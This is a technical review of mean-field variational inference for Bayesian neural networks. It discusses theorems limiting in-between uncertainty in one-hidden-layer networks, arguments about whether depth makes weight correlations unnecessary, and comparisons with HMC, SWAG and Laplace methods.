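Odgers and colleagues make two arguments that networks behave in the same way. First, the training loss of a deep network is typically flat in most directions of weight space and steep in a few, as in the example with 1,024 weights. Second, they used the mean-field optimizer IVON to train two depth-2 networks, with 16 and 512 units per layer, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the curve reasonably well on average, and the wider network had much wider uncertainty bands around the data. That is the predicted direction, but without an exact posterior for comparison, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the bands' extra width is error. They call the evidence preliminary, and their conference slides describe the extension to deep learning as a conjecture.

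Several of the steps above fail once there is a hidden layer. In linear regression the approximation's mean was exact, so only the variance needed attention. A network's posterior is not Gaussian, and the mean can be badly wrong. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some very wide networks the best mean-field fit does not model the data at all. Lowering the temperature by the cold-posterior recipe leaves the mean unchanged in linear regression, but is not guaranteed to do so in a network. Networks also have many weight settings that give the same function, and *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the extra peaks and ridges this creates in the posterior add to the variational gap. In linear regression each function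 corresponds to exactly one setting of the weights, so comparisons in weight space and function space are equivalent.

Another difference could favour networks. Hinton and van Camp defended the mean-field fit by conjecturing that training can move to a region where the weights are less correlated. This cannot happen in linear regression, because the precision matrix depends only on the inputs, not on the weights. It may happen in a network, so the linear results cannot settle whether the conjecture is right.

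Describing the two-weight model by the sum and difference of its weights, each divided by $\sqrt2$, leaves the prior unchanged and removes the posterior correlation. The mean-field fit is then exact, and the gap of 0.83 nats disappears. Rotating the weights onto the principal components of the inputs does the same for any linear regression with equal prior variances. In a network, the inputs to the last layer are the outputs of the hidden units, which change with the earlier weights, so no fixed rotation removes the correlations everywhere.

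## One hidden layer and two separated clusters of data

In linear regression on raw inputs, the exact predictive variance $x^\top S x$ is convex in the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it is therefore also low in the gap between them. This is correct for a linear function, which cannot bend in the gap, but a network with a hidden layer can, so its exact posterior should give higher variance between the clusters than at them. Foong and colleagues call this extra variance in-between uncertainty, and they proved that a one-hidden-layer network with independent Gaussian weights can often show very little of it. This failure matters when people predict between points they have measured, such as when they estimate the temperature between two weather stations or tune a setting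 from a few trial runs.

### Error bars in the gap

Their test problem has two inputs and two clusters of training points, around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network has one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and the noise standard deviation is 0.1. They fitted a mean-field Gaussian by maximizing the ELBO for 100,000 steps. For reference, they drew 250,000 HMC samples from the same network's posterior and computed the infinite-width Gaussian process. They then compared the error bars along the diagonal that joins the clusters.

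HMC and the Gaussian process both gave much wider error bars near the origin than at the clusters, while the mean-field error bars were as narrow in the gap as at the data. The mean-field standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's in the gap. At the clusters it was somewhat too large, as in linear regression. The size of these errors depends on the prior. The main runs used a wide prior ($\sigma_w = 4$), which gives the output a prior standard deviation between 10 and 15 at the clusters. With $\sigma_w = \sqrt2$, the fit was less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data. Starting the optimizer from larger weight variances made no significant difference.

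*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, an earlier workshop paper by Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), uses a network with two hidden units to show where the extra variance comes from. With one input and positive weights, the network's output is flat at first, starts to rise where the first unit switches on, and rises more steeply where the second does. Suppose there are many observations at $x_1$ and many at $x_2$, where the target is higher. The data determine the output at both points but leave the positions of the two kinks open, and different positions give different outputs between the points.

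Moving a kink also changes the output at $x_2$ unless the other weights shift to compensate. Independent weights cannot do this, so any uncertainty about the kinks makes the outputs at the data points uncertain too. A mean-field fit must then either fit the data badly or give the relevant weights tiny variances, which the KL term penalizes. The workshop paper reports that, in practice, the fit switches off some hidden units so that fewer weights need a tiny variance.

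### A bound on the variance between two points

Theorem 1 of Foong and colleagues applies to any fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, however many, whose weights and offsets all have independent Gaussian distributions. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$, and a point $r$ on the straight segment between them. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

- the segment contains the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are;
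- the segment crosses a coordinate plane $x_d = 0$ at right angles, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

Then

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \le \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)]$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, each variance is 0.01, so the variance between them is at most 0.02 and the standard deviation at most 0.141. The exact posterior might have a standard deviation of 1 or 10 there.

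### Where independence enters the proof

Write the network as $f(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \psi(a_i(x)) + b$, where $\psi(a) = \max(0, a)$ and $a_i(x) = u_i \cdot x + c_i$ is the input to hidden unit $i$. Let $\theta_{\text{in}}$ stand for all the hidden-layer weights $u_i$ and offsets $c_i$. The law of total variance splits the predictive variance in two:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}]\big]}_{\text{output-weight part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}]\big]}_{\text{hidden-unit part}}$$

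The output-weight part is the variance that the output weights cause while the hidden units stay fixed, averaged over the hidden units. When the hidden units are fixed, $f$ is a sum of independent random weights times known numbers, and the variances simply add:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \theta_{\text{in}}] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[v_i]\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b]$$

Each $a_i$ changes linearly with $x$, so $\psi(a_i)^2$ is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, and is therefore convex. Sums of convex functions with nonnegative coefficients are also convex, as are averages of convex functions, so this part of the variance is never larger in the gap than at the end of the gap where it is larger.

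If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, v_j)\, \psi(a_i)\psi(a_j)$ for each pair of units, and a negative covariance could cancel variance at the data while leaving it in the gap. For example, a network with one input and three fixed hidden units, $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, could have output weights $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Its output is then a triangle of height $z$ at $x = 0$ and is zero outside $-1 < x < 1$. The table compares the variance of this output with that from three independent weights with the same variances of 1, 4 and 1.

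| Input $x$ | Variance, correlated weights | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

The hidden-unit part is the variance due to the hidden units when the output weights are fixed at their means. Since the units are independent, it equals $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[v_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[\psi(a_i(x))]$. The variance of a single unit's output is not convex, but it has a weaker property along the lines that the theorem allows. In the direction in which the unit's average input increases, the variance keeps growing past the origin (or the coordinate plane), and it is never smaller there than at the mirror-image point on the other side. The unit's variance at $r$ is therefore at most its variance at the endpoint in that direction. The average input increases toward $p$ for some units and toward $q$ for others, so the bound is the sum of the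 variances at the two endpoints and not the larger one.

In an appendix, Foong and colleagues state the bound for a broader family, in which the output weights may depend on the hidden-layer weights. The bound does not hold for all of that family, because the proof uses one fixed mean for each output weight. In the triangle example, let the hidden-layer weights have a very small variance, and let $z$ be +1 if the first unit's offset is above its mean and −1 if it is below. The output variance is then about 1 in the middle and almost zero at the ends, although the output weights are independent given the hidden-layer weights. Theorem 1 is unaffected, since it assumes that all the weights are independent. Correlations between layers, like correlations among output weights, can evidently produce in-between uncertainty.

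Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps switching off random units at prediction time and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty, obeys a stricter bound. If it drops only hidden units, the hidden-layer weights are fixed, so the hidden-unit part of the variance is zero and the whole predictive variance is convex. Theorem 2 therefore holds on every straight line, and if the standard deviation is 0.1 at two points, it cannot exceed 0.1 between them. If the method also drops inputs, the variance need not be convex, but at the origin it still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surrounds the origin.

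The workshop paper had already traced the problem to the output weights by experiment. Foong and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on points from a sine curve with a gap. One had independent Gaussians on all its weights, and another had them only on the output weights. Both had convex predictive variance. The third kept its hidden-layer weights fixed and used the exact, fully correlated posterior for the output weights, and its uncertainty increased in the gap.

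### Fitting the variance directly

In a test that bypasses the ELBO, Foong and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to a one-dimensional dataset with two clusters and used the process's predictions at 40 points as the target. They then fitted a mean-field network with one layer of 50 hidden units to this target by least squares for 50,000 steps.

The mean-field variance was still too low near the origin and too high away from it. The bound forces this compromise, since the variance can rise much in the middle only if it also rises at the ends. Monte Carlo dropout did worse, and its variance was almost constant. Both families could match the target with a second hidden layer, so the limit applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

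### Choosing which points to label

In active learning, a model chooses which data points to have labeled next, usually those where it is least certain. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a ship-propulsion dataset of 11,934 points with 14 inputs each. The inputs vary mostly along one direction, so many points lie roughly between others.

Each run began with five random labelled points. Each of the next 50 steps labelled the point with the highest predictive variance and retrained the model from scratch. The comparison runs labelled random points instead. The table gives the root-mean-square error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs. The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts their average has an error of about 1.

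| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

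Active learning reduced the Gaussian process's error by a factor of about three at every depth. It increased the one-layer mean-field network's error sixfold, making the network hardly better than always predicting the average. The harm shrank with depth, and at four layers active and random selection were about equal, partly because the error with random selection rose from 0.15 at one layer to 0.32 at four. The four-layer network with active learning still had twice the error of the one-layer network with random points.

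The inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin. The Gaussian process chose points to label from the corners of every cluster. The one-layer mean-field network chose none from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin. Its uncertainty was lowest for clusters near the origin that it had never sampled and highest for distant clusters that it had sampled heavily. Theorem 1 predicts roughly this pattern. The variance of Monte Carlo dropout did not fall where it had already labelled many points, so it kept choosing points from the same regions.

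Foong and colleagues chose Naval because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the experiment shows that the failure can be severe but gives little evidence of how common it is. Farquhar argues that active learning is generally a poor test of posterior quality because its usual set-ups have difficulties unrelated to the posterior, such as the biased sample that results when a model picks its own training points. The Gaussian process faced the same bias and did well, which weakens that objection here. But the table does not show whether the mean-field fit did badly because it chose bad points or would have learned poorly even from good ones. Training it on the points that the Gaussian process chose would separate these explanations.

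### Holding out the middle third

Researchers often test Bayesian networks on a standard set of small regression datasets from the UCI repository, holding out a random tenth or so of the data. Most of these test points lie close to training points, so a method without in-between uncertainty can score well. For the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues built harder splits of nine datasets. They sorted the data by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third, then repeated this for every input.

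The score is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the true target, so higher is better. The table covers two datasets and networks with 50 tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped function), and it includes standard errors for the gap splits.

| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained setting of the weights | −1.12 | −104.5 ± 61.6 | 5.48 | −260 ± 47 |
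| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 ± 59.5 | 5.79 | −385 ± 82 |
| Full covariance | −1.76 | −9.2 ± 4.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 ± 0.1 |
| Linearized Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 ± 2.8 | 6.40 | −15.7 ± 4.3 |

For a Gaussian prediction, a score of −385 means that the typical error is about 28 times the predicted standard deviation. The mean-field fit scored no better on these splits than a network with no weight uncertainty. With ReLU units it scored worse, at −1,962 on Naval against −886 for the network without weight uncertainty. The errors on Energy are so large relative to the averages that a few splits probably account for most of the poor result, so the evidence from Naval is stronger.

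Linearized Laplace starts from the Laplace approximation with correlated weights. To make predictions, it replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, so the model becomes a linear regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Of the methods in the workshop paper, it was the only one that did well on the standard splits and avoided the worst failures on the gap splits. The full-covariance fit beat it on the Naval gap but was the worst of the four on the standard splits, which Foong and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimizing so many covariances. On the other seven datasets, the mean-field fit and linearized Laplace scored about the same on the gap splits, so the lack of in-between uncertainty had little effect on the scores there.

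The splits are still in use. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates on eight UCI datasets with the middle third held out. *ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) holds out only the middle tenth and reports very different results. On Naval, its mean-field networks scored 3.4 on both the standard and the gap splits. Its reference method, the No-U-Turn sampler (a self-tuning form of HMC), scored 3.2 on the standard splits and about −1,095 on the gap splits.

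This doesn't mean that the exact posterior is worse than the approximation. On Naval, a single trained setting of the weights scored 4.5 on both kinds of split, so the narrower gap there evidently required no extra uncertainty. The sampler scored −27 on the Wine dataset's standard splits, which suggests that it had not converged. On Energy, the mean-field networks fell only from −2.0 to −2.4, but their error on the standard splits was about five times that of the single setting. They had probably learned wide error bars everywhere, which would partly protect their score in a gap. Neither version of the test compares a method with the exact posterior.

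### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 applies only to some lines, depending on where the origin is. With one input and clusters at −1 and 3, it limits the variance between −1 and 1 but not between 1 and 3. If the clusters are at 1 and 3, it doesn't limit the variance anywhere in the gap. Practitioners usually shift their data to have mean zero, which tends to put the origin in the middle of the gap but doesn't guarantee it.

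The bound also weakens quickly away from those lines. Foong and colleagues extend it to a box centred on the origin, where the variance at any point is at most the sum of the variances at the corners. With two inputs and a standard deviation of 0.1 at each corner, the standard deviation inside the box can be at most 0.2. With Naval's 14 inputs, the box has 16,384 corners and the limit is 12.8, which rules out almost nothing. So the theorem alone cannot explain the Naval results, and Foong and colleagues describe it as a possible symptom of a related problem in higher dimensions. To test lines in general, they placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions. One-layer mean-field networks again lacked in-between uncertainty, and were often more certain between the clusters than at them.

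The type of hidden unit also matters. The proof is for ReLU units, and the tanh networks in the workshop paper failed in the same way. But Foong and colleagues point to a published mean-field fit with bell-shaped units that has wider error bars in a gap. Each bell-shaped unit affects the output only near its centre, so its weights can be uncertain without disturbing the fit elsewhere.

The theorem's implications are less clear for classification than for regression. Its general form allows several outputs, so it limits the variance of each class score in a one-layer classifier. However, the predicted probabilities also depend on the average scores, and a classifier can be undecided between two classes in a gap even if its weights have no uncertainty. The limit on variance therefore doesn't show that the predictions there are overconfident.

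Recent comparisons with sampling mostly find the same error in small networks. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) fitted a tanh network with 141 weights to data with a gap between −0.2 and 0.2. Compared with HMC, variational inference gave too little uncertainty in the gap and just beyond the ends of the data, and too much where the data lay. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression.

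Rønning and colleagues report a partial exception. They fitted curves to data with a gap, using networks of 5 and 100 hidden units. In the larger network, the mean-field error bars became wider in the gap, but they also became too wide at the data. They call these one-layer networks, but they give the larger one 10,100 weights, and a single hidden layer of 100 units with one input needs only about 300. The larger network may have had a second hidden layer, in which case Theorem 1 does not apply.

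*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) is more favourable to mean-field fits. In its single-layer networks, HMC beat the mean-field fit only in accuracy, and in deeper networks and on unfamiliar data the mean-field fit was often about as accurate as HMC. But a test-set average shows a failure in a gap in the training data only if enough test points fall there.

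## Deeper networks and whether independent weights are enough

The one-layer bound on in-between uncertainty does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers, and most networks in use have many more. In 2020 two groups disagreed about how much depth helps the mean-field Gaussian. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a deep network can turn independent weights into a rich distribution over functions, so modelling the correlations is rarely worth the extra computation. Foong and colleagues proved that good mean-field approximations exist for deep networks, but found in small regression problems that maximizing the ELBO did not find them.

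Farquhar and colleagues proposed two hypotheses. Under the Weight Distribution Hypothesis, for any network with a full-covariance Gaussian over its weights, there is a deeper network with independent weights whose predictions have a similar distribution. Under the True Posterior Hypothesis, for any exact posterior predictive distribution, a sufficiently deep and wide network has some distribution with independent weights whose predictions match it as closely as desired. Neither hypothesis implies that variational inference will find a suitable distribution.

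### How depth creates correlations

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit that has no activation function:

$$f(x) = u\,(v_1 x_1 + v_2 x_2)$$

The effective coefficients of the two inputs are $uv_1$ and $uv_2$. Suppose the three weights are independent, $u$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05. A draw with a large $u$ then has two large coefficients. Their covariance is $\mathbb{V}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v_1]\,\mathbb{E}[v_2] = 0.25$, and each has a variance of 0.253, so their correlation is 0.99. If $v_2$ has mean −1 instead, the correlation is −0.99.

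Two such units can reproduce the two-weight posterior that the mean-field fit got wrong in linear regression, where nine observations at (1, 1) left the weights with a correlation of −0.9. Fix the first-layer weights so that

$$f(x) = u_1(x_1 + x_2) + u_2(x_1 - x_2)$$

and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent Gaussians with variances 1/38 and 1/2. The coefficients $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$ then each have variance 10/19 and a correlation of exactly −0.9, as in the exact posterior.

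Farquhar and colleagues worked this out for linear networks of any depth. Without activation functions, the layers collapse into a single matrix $M$, the product of the weight matrices, and the distribution of this product matrix determines the distribution over functions. With two layers of independent weights, two entries of $M$ can be correlated only if they share a row or a column. With three layers, $M = W^{(3)}W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$, any two entries can be correlated. For entries $M_{ab}$ and $M_{cd}$ that share neither a row nor a column, the covariance is

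$$\sum_{i,k} \mathbb{E}[W^{(3)}_{ai}]\,\mathbb{E}[W^{(3)}_{ci}]\;\mathbb{V}[W^{(2)}_{ik}]\;\mathbb{E}[W^{(1)}_{kb}]\,\mathbb{E}[W^{(1)}_{kd}]$$

Each middle weight $W^{(2)}_{ik}$ contributes to every entry of $M$, so its uncertainty makes the entries vary together. If all the means are positive, every term in the sum is positive, so no terms cancel.

The matrix-variate Gaussian is a special case. Let $M = ABC$, where $A$ and $C$ are fixed and the entries of $B$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The covariance of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{kl}$ is then $(AA^\top)_{ik}\,(C^\top C)_{jl}$. This is the Kronecker-factored form with row matrix $AA^\top$ and column matrix $C^\top C$, and $A$ and $C$ can be chosen to give any row and column matrices. A three-layer linear network with independent weights can therefore match any one-layer network with a matrix-variate Gaussian over its weights.

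A product of layers with independent weights cannot do everything that one full-covariance layer can. Three 100 × 100 layers of independent weights have 60,000 adjustable parameters, against about 50 million for one full-covariance layer of that size, and Farquhar and colleagues don't believe a deep product can produce every covariance matrix. So for linear networks they proved only a weaker version of the Weight Distribution Hypothesis, with the matrix-variate Gaussian in place of full covariance. They also intended the construction as a tool for analysis, not as a method.

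Others have since used the effect on purpose. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each $m \times n$ weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ each have $r$ columns, and puts independent distributions on the entries of $A$ and $B$. For a 100 × 100 layer with $r = 5$, this takes 2,000 means and variances instead of 20,000. Weights that share a factor become correlated, but every draw of the weight matrix has rank at most $r$.

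### From linear networks to ReLU

A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear. Near a given input, as long as no unit switches on or off, the network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix. Farquhar and colleagues call this matrix the local product matrix. It is the product of the weight matrices, with the rows for the switched-off units set to zero. Drawing many sets of weights gives a distribution over local product matrices at that input.

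They proved that with three or more layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in this matrix can be correlated. The proof requires an activation function whose slope is never zero, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary ReLU, every unit in a layer could be off, meaning it outputs zero, and this would break the chain of products. To see how often this happens, they trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and drew 100 sets of weights for each of 10,000 test images. On average, 48.5% of the units were on. An entire layer was off in only four cases, and never more than one layer at a time.

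The local product matrix can also have a distribution with several peaks, even though each weight's distribution is a Gaussian with one peak. In a leaky ReLU network with three layers of weights, Farquhar and colleagues inspected 20 entries of the matrix and found more than one peak in 12. They found no such entries in linear networks, so the extra peaks probably come from units that are on in some draws of the weights and off in others.

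These results describe the network near one input, and the region where all the draws are linear may shrink to nothing as more are drawn. But in-between uncertainty depends on how the function changes from one region to the next, so proving that the coefficients at a single point can be correlated doesn't show whether a mean-field fit will be uncertain in a gap.

### Two proofs that a good approximation exists

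Foong and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that for any continuous function $g$ and any continuous non-negative function $h$ on a bounded region of inputs, some ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights has a predictive mean as close as desired to $g$ and a predictive variance as close as desired to $h$. The variance of such a network can therefore be larger in gaps between the data than near the data.

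The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer, and the output is

$$f(x) = w_1\,\psi(a_1(x)) + w_2\,\psi(a_2(x)) + b$$

where $\psi$ is the ReLU function. The weights below these two units have tiny variances, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ are almost fixed functions of the input. A wide enough first layer can make them any continuous functions. One unit carries the mean: $a_1$ is $g$ minus its smallest value, $w_1$ is almost exactly 1, and the offset $b$ adds the smallest value back. The other carries the variance: $a_2$ is $\sqrt{h}$, and $w_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is then close to $g(x) + w_2\sqrt{h(x)}$, which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$. A single hidden layer can't do this because each of its units can only bend once, so no one unit can trace the shape of $\sqrt{h}$.

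The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, and Foong and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee about covariances between inputs. These covariances are extreme in their construction because all the uncertainty comes from the one number $w_2$. If the data have two gaps, any draw above the mean in one gap is also above it in the other, so labelling one point in either gap would appear to resolve the uncertainty in both.

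Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 4 covers the whole predictive distribution at an input $x$, not only its mean and variance. It uses the idea behind Farquhar's analogy with uniform random numbers, that a suitable function can turn a random draw $z$ from one continuous distribution into a draw from any other. In the first hidden layer, one unit per input passes that input on almost unchanged, and an extra unit supplies $z$ through its offset, which has a standard deviation of 1. The second hidden layer is very wide and approximates the function that turns $z$ into a draw from the posterior predictive distribution at $x$. If that distribution has two peaks, low values of $z$ lead to one peak and high values to the other.

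As in Theorem 3, a single random number drives the predictions at every input, so the construction matches the distribution at each input but not the joint distribution over functions. The last step of the proof also looks doubtful, because two densities need not be close when their cumulative distribution functions are. A density can have fine ripples that hardly change the probability of any interval. The argument does support the claim that interval probabilities match, which is enough for most uses.

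Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons why variational inference may not find such a solution:

- the second hidden layer may have to be extremely wide;
- the weight variances may have to be tiny, and both this and the width can make the ELBO very low;
- it may be hard to choose a prior over weights that gives the intended prior over functions;
- the distribution with the best ELBO over weights need not be the one that is best over functions.

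Tiny variances increase the KL term. A weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's adds about 4.1 nats, even if its mean is zero. A construction with 1,000 such weights therefore adds about 4,100 nats, which it can offset only by fitting the data better.

### Evidence that correlations matter less with depth

Farquhar and colleagues studied the exact posterior on a toy problem called two moons, in which a network has to separate points in two interlocking crescents. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on 500 points, making the deeper ones narrower so that each had about 1,000 weights. For each depth they ran HMC 20 times and kept 1,000 samples from each run. They isolated one peak of the posterior by fitting a mixture of full-covariance Gaussians to the samples and keeping the component with the largest mixture weight. They then measured how much worse the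 best diagonal Gaussian was than that component.

The error from ignoring correlations between weights was large with one hidden layer but shrank rapidly with more layers. This held for both KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It also held for ReLU, two kinds of leaky ReLU and linear networks.

This is the most direct support so far for Hinton and van Camp's conjecture that a network has regions of weight space where the weights are nearly independent. But each HMC run started at the optimum of a mean-field fit, so the samples come from the kind of region where such a fit settles, and they don't show how common these regions are. The estimates are also rough, since a covariance matrix for 1,000 weights estimated from 1,000 samples is singular or close to it. Sampling became less reliable in deep ReLU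 networks, where the samples' test accuracy fell from 99% with one layer to 75% with ten. That can't explain the whole trend, because leaky ReLU networks showed the same trend while keeping their accuracy.

Full-covariance variational inference is feasible only in very small networks, so Farquhar and colleagues compared it with the mean-field fit in networks with four hidden units per layer, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species. Full covariance scored better on the 50 test flowers with one hidden layer, but the mean-field fit matched it with two or more. Because some runs failed to train, Farquhar and colleagues reported only the ten best of 100 for each method, so this is a comparison of best cases.

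For larger networks they used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent passes through late in training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared a version that treats the weights as independent (diagonal covariance) with one that allows some correlations (low-rank covariance). They found no clear difference in accuracy or likelihood at any of seven depths from 2 to 38. SWAG isn't variational inference, and they caution against relying heavily on this result.

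They also collected published results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The first two rows come from a 2019 paper by Osawa and colleagues, and the rest come from a 2019 paper by Maddox and colleagues. VOGN and Noisy K-FAC are both variational methods; VOGN treats the weights as independent, and Noisy K-FAC uses a matrix-variate Gaussian. Lower is better for negative log-likelihood and calibration error (the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy).

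| Network | Method | Covariance | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Diagonal | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Matrix-variate | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Low-rank | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
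| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Low-rank | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from the table that correlations matter little in large models. That seems right for accuracy but less so for calibration, which is a major reason to use a Bayesian method. The diagonal version of SWAG has at least twice the calibration error of the low-rank version on both networks. VOGN has a much lower calibration error than Noisy K-FAC, but they are different algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed to the covariance alone. On CIFAR-10 the variational methods ranked the other way, with the correlated posterior of Noisy K-FAC reaching 89.4% accuracy and the diagonal posterior of Bayes by Backprop reaching 88.3% on the same network.

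### Evidence that the ELBO loses the uncertainty

Foong and colleagues returned to their regression problem with two clusters of data and fitted networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. They computed an overconfidence ratio at 300 points along the line through the clusters. This ratio is the standard deviation from the infinite-width Gaussian process divided by that of the fitted network. An accurate fit has a ratio near 1 everywhere.

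Adding layers did not improve the mean-field approximation. As with one layer, the mean-field ratio was often near 10 between the clusters and somewhat below 1 at them. HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process at one and two hidden layers, although the two-layer run took a million samples. For deeper networks the Gaussian process was the only reference, and it describes a network of 50 units less well as the number of layers grows. The narrower prior again reduced overconfidence between the clusters but caused underconfidence at them, especially in deep networks. Three-layer networks gave similar results with random pairs of clusters in five dimensions.

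Since Theorem 3 guarantees that better approximations exist, either the optimizer failed to reach them or the ELBO is higher somewhere else. To separate these explanations, Foong and colleagues first trained a two-layer mean-field network for 50,000 steps to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process, including its wide error bars in the gap. They then phased in the ELBO in steps of 10% and trained for 100,000 more steps on the ELBO alone. The in-between uncertainty disappeared, and they concluded that the objective is at least part of the cause.

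A small linear example shows how this can happen. Take the network with two hidden units again, but now learn all six weights:

$$f(x) = u_1(v_{11}x_1 + v_{12}x_2) + u_2(v_{21}x_1 + v_{22}x_2)$$

Every weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data are again nine observations at (1, 1), with an average of 2 and noise variance 1. These observations do not measure the difference between the two coefficients, and the exact posterior variance of the output at (1, −1) is between 4 and 5.

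As in Theorem 3, the first unit carries the mean. We compare two settings of the second unit by how much each lowers the ELBO, through its KL term and the extra error it causes at the data points.

| Setting of the second unit | Variance added at (1, 1) | Variance added at (1, −1) | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_2$ as in the prior; $v_{21}$, $v_{22}$ with means 1 and −1 and standard deviation 0.32 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
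| All means zero; standard deviation 0.30 for $u_2$ and 0.74 for $v_{21}$ and $v_{22}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The setting with nearly the right uncertainty at (1, −1) has an ELBO 2 nats lower than the setting with almost none. The likelihood term depends only on outputs at the training inputs, so the variance at (1, −1) doesn't raise it, while moving the means to 1 and −1 and narrowing the weights around them increases the KL term. In the best mean-field fit of the whole network, the variance at (1, −1) is below 0.45, about a tenth of the exact value. The original problem now occurs one layer down, because $v_{21}$ and $v_{22}$ vary widely in the exact posterior while their sum stays small, and independent weights can't do that.

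The same thing seems to happen at a larger scale. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) tested deep linear networks, the setting in which the product-matrix results are strongest, on 1,000 training points from a linear function of five inputs. The ELBO dropped rapidly as the networks got deeper and wider for methods that treat the layers as independent, including the mean-field fit. A method that lets the layers depend on one another lost much less with depth and did better as the networks widened, so most of the loss came from the approximation, not the model.

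Farquhar and colleagues' own regression figure is in line with this. Their mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units has some in-between uncertainty, with wider error bars in a gap in the data, though not as wide as HMC's. But they used a temperature of 65, chosen after trying values from 0.1 to 100, so they did not fit the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

A later test found more benefit from depth. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (also titled *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*), fitted a wavy one-dimensional curve from 500 points, using one to six hidden layers of 20 units. With ReLU units, the mean-field fit's error and interval coverage generally improved with depth. HMC got worse with depth for ReLU units and no better for sigmoid ones, and they suspect it did not explore the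 posterior properly. Without a reliable HMC reference, the experiment shows that the deeper mean-field fits predicted better, but not that they were closer to the exact posterior.

### Why both sides could be right about their own tests

The two groups do not dispute each other's proofs, and they mostly ran different kinds of test. Foong and colleagues compared the fitted predictive distribution with the exact one for the same prior, at inputs chosen to expose a difference. Farquhar and colleagues compared diagonal Gaussians with correlated ones, either in weight space or by their scores on held-out data. Neither of these last two comparisons involves the exact predictive distribution, and two approximations can score equally well on ImageNet while both are far from the exact posterior.

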